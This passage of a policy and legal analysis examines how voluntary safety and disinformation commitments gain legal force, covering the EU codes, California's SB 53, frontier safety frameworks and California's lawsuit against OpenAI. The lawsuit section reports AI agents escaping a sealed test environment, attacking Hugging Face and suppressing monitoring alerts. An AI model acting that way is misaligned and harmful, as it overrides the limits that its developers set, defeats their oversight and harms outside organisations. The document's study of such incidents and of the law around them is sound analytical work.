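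The third explanation is the change in US politics. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programmes in the United States. The new lists came out on 22 January, two days after Donald Trump's inauguration. The steepest cuts were to fact-checking, which critics in the US had been calling censorship. Quaritsch argues that American political backing and threats of trade retaliation may weaken the platforms' incentive to comply with the Act.

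Yet Meta, which had just abandoned fact-checking in the United States, kept nearly all its fact-checking measures in Europe. Microsoft made the largest cuts. Meta said it would keep reviewing whether the chapter applied to it, and TikTok made its own fact-checking promises conditional on similar services doing the same. Both statements suggest that the companies were waiting to see what their competitors and the Commission would do. Meta planned to replace fact-checkers with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections, but had not introduced them in the European Economic Area by June 2026, according to Medienmanager's *Was Plattformen gegen Desinformation unternehmen* (2026). The United States has no law comparable to the Digital Services Act, so the difference is some evidence that a binding rule can lead companies to keep a promise as well as to trim it, though Meta may simply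 have planned to change its European practice later.

Legal exposure is the best explanation for the timing and for Microsoft's cuts, and politics probably matters most for the conditions that Meta and TikTok attached. The companies' stated reasons do not settle the matter. LinkedIn said that fact-checking measures were out of proportion to its risks. But in its 2024 risk assessment, which the Act requires, it rated election misinformation as likely and critical, a high risk overall, and listed work with outside fact-checkers among its remedies. A regulator can use such reports to test a company's reasons for withdrawing a promise.

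### X outside the code

The Commission reacted strongly in 2023 to X's departure from the code, according to The Journal. Leaving freed X from the code's half-yearly reports and later from audits on the code, but the Act still required X to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, and to undergo yearly audits of its compliance.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. After a committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision, Fabbri (2026) analysed it in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. The Commission found that X's blue checkmarks deceived users, that its advertisement archive was inaccessible and that it restricted researchers' access to public data. X had sold "verified" status to anonymous subscribers after reviews that averaged 53 to 79 seconds per account. The Commission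 compared this with industry standards for verifying accounts, standards that Twitter's old scheme had met. A regulator can therefore judge a company by ordinary industry practice even if the company has left the industry's code.

None of the three findings concerned Article 35, so the decision did not test whether leaving the code counts against a platform. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan for correcting its advertising archive and data access, although the Board had judged the plan insufficient (The Brussels Times, *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*). X then had six months to carry out the plan before submitting an independent audit.

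X stayed in the EU's hate speech code, which became part of the Act's framework in January 2025 and brings the same yearly audits, so legal weight alone does not explain why X left the disinformation code. The hate speech code mostly concerns content that is already illegal, and one of its main promises is to review at least two-thirds of reports within 24 hours. Disinformation is often legal, so a company gives up more discretion by making promises about it. In the 2025 audits, five of the seven largest signatories reported their results on the hate speech code. X did not report on individual commitments, and TikTok had not yet included them.

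### Whether the platforms keep the remaining promises

In March 2026, the signatories published their first reports since the code's recognition, covering the second half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). Reports for the first half of 2026 followed in September. Meta reported removing 5,455,002 advertisements from Facebook and Instagram in that period. It attributed 67,225 of the removals, or about 1.2%, to breaches of its rules on misinformation or inauthentic behaviour. Medienmanager points out that such a figure does not measure how much harmful material Meta missed or how many people saw it, and that not all the companies measure their work in the same way.

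*Accountability in name only* (2026), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, compared the platforms' reports with a survey of expert fact-checkers in 21 EU countries. It found that the platforms' claims to support fact-checking did not match the experts' experience. Fact-checkers are not neutral judges, since many depend on platforms for money, but they know whether a platform answers their messages and uses their work, which outsiders can't tell from the reports.

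The platforms' risk reports under the Act also improved little. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the advocacy groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive change from the first set to the second, published in November 2025, in how the reports treated elections. The review covered both X and the companies still in the code.

The 2025–2026 audits are the first to cover the disinformation code. Some had not yet been published when Scott and Jahangir (2026) surveyed them on 1 December in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Many auditors had declined to judge areas that regulators were already investigating because, they said, the regulators had better information. KPMG, for example, gave no opinion on TikTok's protection of minors, its transparency or its tools for reporting illegal content. If auditors treat the code the same way, they will offer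 few opinions on the commitments that most concern regulators.

Now that the Commission has a full year of reports, it plans to discuss the platforms' commitments with them, but it had not set a date by late September 2026.

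## California's SB 53 and the safety frameworks companies write for themselves

Under both EU codes, a regulator can weigh a company's promise as evidence when it judges a separate duty, but the promise itself isn't legally binding. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes the promise enforceable. A large AI developer must write a safety framework and follow it. If it doesn't, the attorney general can sue, even when no other California rule required the step the company skipped.

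The legislature modeled SB 53's requirement on the safety frameworks that companies were already writing voluntarily. In the act's findings, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, it noted that the major developers had made these frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The state therefore made the frameworks mandatory, without deciding how strict they had to be.

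### How a company's own document becomes binding

Only large frontier developers need a framework, and very few companies qualify. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the computing power at which the EU presumes systemic risk. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

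The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. All ten concern catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

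A large developer must publish its safety framework on its website and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarise the risk assessments it made under the framework. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it has followed the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

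A developer's failure to comply with its own framework is itself grounds for a penalty, and only the attorney general can bring the case, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*. Penalties depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test each new model before release for its ability to help make biological weapons. No other California rule requires that test. If the developer releases a model without it, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the developer also announces that it followed its framework, it commits a second violation, unless the statement was honest and reasonable. But the act's text does not seem to forbid the developer from deleting the promise the day before the release, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification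 within 30 days.

Outsiders would rarely notice the missing test. The act itself doesn't provide for inspections, so detection depends heavily on staff. Employees who assess or manage these risks may report violations, including breaches of the company's own framework, to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate against them.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is low. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and far less for the biggest developers. Under the AI Act, the smaller company could be fined up to €15 million. California's total could rise if a court counted several violations in one episode, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) noted that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

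### What the act leaves to the company

The act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, but sets no minimum for any of them. The developer chooses the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous and the safeguards that follow. It could apparently write that it consults outside assessors when it sees fit. Its reports to the state on internal use are due every three months unless it proposes another reasonable schedule.

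Earlier versions of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, set a revenue threshold of $100 million and let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered. Amendments removed all three provisions to meet opponents' concerns, according to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly. California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but they regulate who may conduct audits and don't require developers to have one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

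There is a good argument for leaving tests out of the statute, since they can soon become outdated. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it gave developers flexibility in how they implemented safety measures. But this flexibility also means that a company that follows a weak framework complies with the law just as a company with a strict one does.

OpenAI asked for an even looser arrangement in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). In August 2025, Chris Lehane, who runs the company's global affairs, urged Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements once they had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The agency he had in mind was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for national security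 risks. He argued that such bodies can run tests that require sensitive information and security expertise a state lacks. OpenAI (2025) published the request the next day and added that large firms could absorb the cost of overlapping rules, while young companies often could not.

Lehane's point about expertise is reasonable, but his proposal that the signature alone should count would have given the European code more legal force in California than it has in the EU. There, even a signatory that keeps every commitment in the code has only evidence of compliance, which the AI Office may reject.

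The final act contains a much narrower version of the idea. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standard counts as complying with the state's reporting rules to the extent that it meets that standard. Failing to meet it breaches the state act. The act has no such clause for foreign codes or for the duty to follow a framework.

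### Why vague promises are safer

A company can breach only the commitments it has written down. It could easily break a promise of 200 hours of outside testing before each release, but would almost never break a promise to test "as appropriate". A lawyer trying to limit exposure under SB 53 would therefore remove numbers, deadlines and automatic triggers, and cover the ten subjects in general terms.

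Developers have an incentive to keep their frameworks vague, but the fines alone probably don't make it strong. If a promised test would delay a major release by a month, the delay would cost far more than a $1 million fine. A public finding that a developer had broken its safety promises would also do more damage than the fine, since customers, investors and other governments would learn of it. So the pressure to be vague comes mostly from concern for reputation, though a vague framework also hurts a developer's reputation when people read it.

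Under SB 53, a developer that weakens a specific promise in its framework must publish its reasons, but one that starts with a vague framework does not have to explain why it is vague. The act is therefore likely to protect existing specific promises better than it encourages new ones.

### A model of optional promises

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2022) gave a more hopeful account of enforced promises in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They modelled teams racing for a large prize. A team that skips safety work develops *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything. The model counts gains per round of development, so speed is valuable in itself.

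If two teams both cut corners, they do better on average than two safe teams only when *s*(1 − *p*) > 1, which means that *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. But an individual team is tempted to cut corners at much higher risks, because a fast team beats a safe one outright and takes the whole prize. Against a rival that is equally likely to be fast or safe, cutting corners pays whenever

*p* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

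Suppose that skipping safety work makes a team 1.5 times as fast. When the risk of disaster is between 33% and 78%, the teams would be better off if they all worked safely, but each does better by skipping safety work. Punishing every team that skips it helps in this range. Below 33%, the same punishment slows teams whose risks are worth taking in the model. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

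Han and colleagues therefore let each team choose whether to pledge to work safely, and punished only teams that broke their pledge. A careful team could rely on a rival that had also pledged. When teams copied whichever strategies earned most, this arrangement led to the better outcome in all the short races they considered.

The result assumes that the pledge has a fixed meaning, that somebody can tell whether a team has kept it, and that the punishment is large enough to matter. The model also counts only the teams' own gains and losses. If a disaster would harm the public too, society should tolerate much less risk than the 33% in this example.

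The most important difference between SB 53 and the model is that a large developer must have a framework but can decide what it promises, whereas teams in the model can refuse the pledge but can't write an easier one. The EU's code for AI models is closer to the model in this respect, since everyone who signs a given chapter commits to the same content, though breaking that code isn't an offence in itself.

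### How specific the frameworks were

By December 2025, twenty companies had joined the Seoul commitments, but only twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Stelling and colleagues, of the research group SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The youth of the field can't explain the gap between 18% and 54%, because at least one company had already written each of the stronger commitments,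 though it may explain some of the remaining gap to 100%.

The frameworks were weakest on the parts needed to judge whether a company had kept its commitments. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and several measured their risks relative to competitors, which would let companies lower their standards together. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero.

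These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and acknowledged that this involved subjective judgment. Their benchmark is also demanding, since nuclear operators and airlines had decades of accidents to learn from.

The study is still a useful baseline because the companies wrote these documents before SB 53 took effect, so the frameworks were already vague when there was no state penalty for breaking them. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments over time without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell sensible revisions from retreats because the frameworks lacked change logs. SB 53 addresses this problem by requiring large developers to justify material changes. Scoring the frameworks again and comparing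 developers covered by the act with those below its thresholds would show whether the act also made covered developers' promises vaguer.

### What the developers changed

| Developer | Before SB 53 took effect | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy with conditional commitments, from 2023 | Separate framework for legal compliance; public goals replace some voluntary commitments |
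| OpenAI | Looser Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Separate Frontier Governance Framework; Preparedness Framework under revision |
| Google DeepMind | Third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Version 3.1, with stricter security against misuse |

Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond the law. When Anthropic announced this arrangement, it praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as competition intensified.

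On 24 February 2026, less than two months after the act took effect, Anthropic rewrote the voluntary policy. The original committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes its plans for reducing risk in a roadmap of goals, which it describes as nonbinding and promises to grade itself on.

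Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, in a political climate hostile to regulation. Third, some of the safeguards planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, had judged that the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

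Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. This is a fair point, since keeping a hollow commitment would have looked better. The new policy also added published risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Still, a promise to introduce safeguards before going further constrains a company more than a goal it grades itself on.

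There is no direct evidence that SB 53 prompted the change, and Anthropic's use of two documents makes it a weak explanation. If only the compliance framework is enforceable, softening the voluntary policy gains Anthropic little legal protection. But the act defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so the attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy is also a framework. The act's ban on misleading statements also covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, in any document. These provisions gave Anthropic some legal reason to prefer goals to commitments, but its own explanation accounts for the timing at least as well.

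OpenAI loosened its rules earlier, in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53. Its Preparedness Framework, which governs its model releases, had ruled out releasing any model rated above medium risk. Under the updated version, OpenAI would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar (Fortune, 2025). By July 2026 it also had a separate Frontier Governance Framework (ConductAtlas, 2026). That document applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to California and EU rules, while the Preparedness Framework itself goes beyond what the law requires, according to TokenFeed's *OpenAI publishes rules for the thing it is building* (2026). Much like Anthropic, OpenAI now has one document for legal compliance and another for its broader commitments. It may have separated them to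 keep its ambitious promises out of the attorney general's reach, or it may simply have needed a single document for several regulators.

Google DeepMind shows less sign of narrowing its framework. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework as its most comprehensive yet, one week before Newsom signed SB 53. Version 3.1, released in April 2026, raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, judged it an improvement overall but found that the new governance section was thin and that the framework still relied on internal judgment.

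OpenAI loosened its framework well before the California act existed, Anthropic softened its voluntary policy afterwards, and Google tightened at least one standard under the new law. The platforms, by contrast, cut their promises on disinformation just before these gained legal weight. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Competition explains this industry-wide retreat better than the California act does.

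### The Midas Project's allegation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as having high cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework. It said the framework required safeguards for such models against behaviour like deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI disputed the claim, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

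OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked such autonomy. OpenAI had already acknowledged in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

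Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Neither critic is neutral, since OpenAI had subpoenaed both groups in its litigation with Elon Musk, according to The Decoder. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

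Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends largely on how the framework is interpreted. In the same report, OpenAI wrote that it monitored internal use after the fact, and that this would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment. If the framework did require safeguards against those risks, OpenAI came close to admitting that it didn't have them.

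The act's good-faith exception covers a company's statements but not its failure to follow its framework, which helps the critics on this point. OpenAI would probably not be penalized for claiming that it complied if its reading was honest and reasonable, but a court that adopted the Midas Project's reading could still find that OpenAI had failed to follow its framework. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally to serve its purposes, but it doesn't direct them to resolve ambiguity in a framework against the company that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts.

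The attorney general's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI later in the year, covered in the next section, arose from the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to pick its own plan, change it when necessary, and not violate it or lie about it. His summary of the act is nearly exact. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending one sentence of its framework before the release and publishing its reasons. The episode gives developers a reason to write their frameworks more clearly, but also to put less in them.

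### The July break-in and the demand for more law

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different limit. SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers theft of model weights or loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain deception by a model against its developer. Nobody was killed or injured in the Hugging Face attack, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED reported that the law didn't require OpenAI to tell the state. For incidents the law doesn't cover, a company's own framework may be the only enforceable rule, and the company decides what that framework covers.

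In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Days later it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had lobbied against the bill a year earlier, although OpenAI maintains that it only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards.

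The new request may be sincere, but it also suits OpenAI commercially. The company said that its own new safeguards had brought great cost and delay to its research, and a law requiring the same of its rivals would remove that disadvantage. Darren Kimura, the chief executive of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change could protect established developers from competition, but that the protections might be necessary. A voluntary measure can thus increase demand for law, because the company that adopts it wants its competitors bound as well.

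### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a final, amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds of computing power and revenue, and also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. The biggest differences, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), are that developers must report incidents within 72 hours and that a new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules. If that office can specify what a framework has to contain, it could prevent the vagueness that SB 53 allows. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

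Illinois will require the independent audits that California dropped. From 2028, large developers must undergo annual audits of whether they follow their frameworks and give the state the full reports, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Auditors will find it hard to judge whether a company tested "as appropriate", so the audits should reward developers who make specific promises and keep them. But the audits will also make specific promises riskier. The platforms trimmed their disinformation commitments shortly before annual audits began to cover them, and AI developers could do the same before 2028.

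## California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the legal force of safety statements

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, although SB 53 did not require the company to tell the state about it. Attorney General Rob Bonta relied on two older and broader laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Part of his case is that OpenAI misled people about how carefully it tested its models. A company can be liable for describing its safety measures falsely even where no law requires it to describe them.

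### What California alleges

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack, with its usual protections against dangerous cyber activity switched off. Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, escaped a test environment that was supposed to be sealed and attacked Hugging Face over the internet for about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it.

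In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI gave assurances that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, and that its sandboxes (sealed test environments) were strong enough to stop a model from doing damage outside them. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped, and that it did not follow its own internal policies.

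OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK pointed out in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

Some of the state's best evidence comes from OpenAI. After the attack, the company admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These admissions would be hard to reconcile with a promise of constant oversight, so much will depend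 on the exact wording and dates of OpenAI's assurances.

The first claim falls under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges misleading safety statements and unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe tests outweighs their social value.

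A company's statements can matter to the nuisance claim even if the company broke no promise. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and Bonta uses those warnings to argue that it knew the risk.

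The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and return the money it gained through them, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total would depend mostly on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe at most $400,000. But courts can also count deceptive communications as violations. In 2020, a California judge counted about 275,000 violations in Johnson & Johnson's deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants and ordered the company to pay about $344 million, which an appeals court reduced to $302 million. A false statement that many customers read could therefore cost a company more than breaking its SB 53 framework, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

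OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singled out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. His reply did not address whether the earlier assurances were accurate. No court has ruled on either claim.

### Why the case can do without SB 53

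The state bases its case on the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law has advantages for the state because it has no good-faith exception like SB 53's and is not limited to catastrophic risks. The state also had reason to avoid a case about a framework, since the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex had shown how easily such a case becomes an argument over the framework's wording.

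California could in principle use its Unfair Competition Law to enforce SB 53. Under that law's "unlawful" branch, a court can treat a breach of almost any other law as an unfair business practice. LawAI, a research group on AI law, expects AB 2013 to be enforced this way. AB 2013 is a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data but has no enforcement clause.

Bonta could also draw on a binding agreement that OpenAI signed with him in 2025, when he cleared its corporate restructuring. The agreement included security commitments, such as an internal committee to review each model's safety. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relayed this from Politico. The state can enforce a commitment of this kind without a deception claim, because the company owes the duty to the state directly.

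### Kasky v. Nike and the law of deception

To show a fraudulent practice under California law, the attorney general must prove that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public. He does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that any particular person relied on the statement or lost money, though private plaintiffs have to show more.

The leading case on voluntary statements is Kasky v. Nike. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of tolerating abusive conditions in the Asian factories that made its products. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. It said, among other things, that workers received legal wages and were protected from physical and sexual abuse. No law required Nike to make these statements. Marc Kasky, a Californian who did not claim to have been harmed himself, sued in 1998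 under the state's Unfair Competition Law and a related statute on false advertising.

Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate, where the First Amendment protects even many mistaken statements. In 2002 the California Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to three. It treated the statements as commercial speech because Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to likely customers in order to sell products. Commercial speech has no constitutional protection if it is false or misleading, but the court did not decide whether Nike's claims were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without a decision, and Nike settled that year by paying $1.5 million to a group that monitors factories.

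OpenAI's position closely resembles Nike's. Nike's statements concerned how it made its shoes, and OpenAI's assurances about sandboxes and monitoring concern how it develops its models. OpenAI could reply that a company's views on AI risk belong to public debate, and it would probably be right about much of what its leaders write, such as an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman, giving his opinion on whether broad access to AI makes the world safer. But a statement that researchers constantly watch the company's tests is a factual claim about its operations.

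Courts also distinguish claims about present conduct from promises about the future. A broken promise was not necessarily false when made, but it was false if the company never meant to keep it, or if the promise implied something untrue about existing practice, such as that a testing team was already in place. The state's allegations about strict control and oversight concern OpenAI's current practice, so they mostly avoid the problem of showing that a promise was false when made.

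### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide, and only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce that ban. To prove deception, the commission must show a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

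Materiality may be the hardest element to prove in a case about AI safety promises. A customer who buys a chatbot to draft emails may not care how the developer isolates its experimental models, but a hospital that connects an AI agent to its records probably does. The commission could also argue that a developer that advertises its caution must expect some customers to choose it for that reason.

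The FTC has used this power for years against companies that broke privacy policies they had published voluntarily. A first deception case usually ends in an order, not a fine, but violating the order can lead to large penalties. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the commission accused it of breaking privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. A settlement can thus make a voluntary promise binding without new legislation. Supporters of enforcing the White House accord through the FTC would rely on the same power.

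On 14 October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny relayed in *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

### Negligence, custom and internal policies

Deception law penalises misleading statements, while negligence law compensates people for harm. To succeed in negligence, a plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to take that care, and thereby caused damage. A voluntary promise can affect both whether the duty exists and the standard of care it requires.

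A promise can create a duty under the doctrine of negligent undertaking. Someone who takes on a task that protects other people, even for free, must do it with reasonable care. A person who is physically hurt can sue if the careless work increased the danger, if the defendant had taken over a duty that somebody else owed to the victim, or if someone relied on the work. If a developer offers to screen a hospital's AI agents for dangerous behaviour, the hospital cancels its own checks as a result, and the developer screens them badly, a patient injured by an agent would have a reasonable case.

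A general pledge to develop AI safely is much less likely to create such a duty, because courts look for a specific task the defendant took on. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched silicone's toxicity for an affiliated company, Dow Corning. The California Supreme Court held that this research did not make Dow Chemical responsible for the safety of implants its affiliate later sold. The requirement of physical harm is another obstacle, because the Hugging Face attack injured nobody.

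Promises can also influence what counts as reasonable care. Courts accept an industry's customs as evidence of it but don't treat them as conclusive. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

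Applied to AI, this means that if most developers had promised and carried out outside testing, a competitor without such testing would have to explain why. California's legislature has described safety frameworks as an industry best practice, which a plaintiff could quote. But custom helps plaintiffs little where the frameworks are vague, and it loosens if developers all loosen the same promise. Under Hand's ruling, however, developers cannot lower the legal standard simply by agreeing to do less.

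Courts disagree on whether breaking an internal policy stricter than the law can be evidence of a company's negligence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court allowed a jury to consider a police department's own safety rules as evidence of reasonable care when deciding whether an officer had driven carelessly. The jury could still find that the rules required more than the law did. New York's highest court gave defendants more protection in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005). It held that an opera house was not negligent for failing to follow its own practice of having ushers escort latecomers, because that practice went beyond ordinary care.

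The New York rule protects defendants whose policies demand more than ordinary care, but a judge must know what ordinary care is to apply it. That is manageable in cases about tugs and theatres, but almost no court has defined ordinary care for frontier AI, so a company's own policy may be the best available evidence of which precautions were practical. OpenAI's alleged failure to follow its policies could therefore matter even if no court treated them as binding.

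### Investors and European consumers

Investors can sue over safety statements too. Under the main US rule against securities fraud, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false statement about something material in connection with buying or selling securities, and that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's published accident rates and its statements about its commitment to safety. A judge allowed the case to proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

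Vague statements usually don't create legal liability. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court dismissed a claim based on general statements about integrity and compliance because it thought no reasonable investor would rely on them. This gives companies another reason to avoid specific promises, although a company that says nothing specific about safety may find it harder to raise money.

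Anthropic plans to list its shares on the stock market. If the document that registers shares for a public offering contains a materially false statement, buyers can generally sue the company without proving that it meant to mislead them. An inaccurate description of Anthropic's safety practices in that document would therefore be riskier for the company than the same description on its website.

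Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader misleads consumers if it tells them that it is bound by a code of conduct and then breaks a commitment in it. The commitment must be firm and verifiable, and the breach must be likely to change the average consumer's decision about a purchase. So a developer that signed the code of practice for AI models and told consumers so could face a claim under consumer law if it broke one of the firmer commitments, even though breaking the code is not itself a breach of the AI Act. A developer that signed without telling customers would be much less exposed to such a claim. The directive does not cover sales to other businesses, which are an important market for AI developers.

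### One promise in three places

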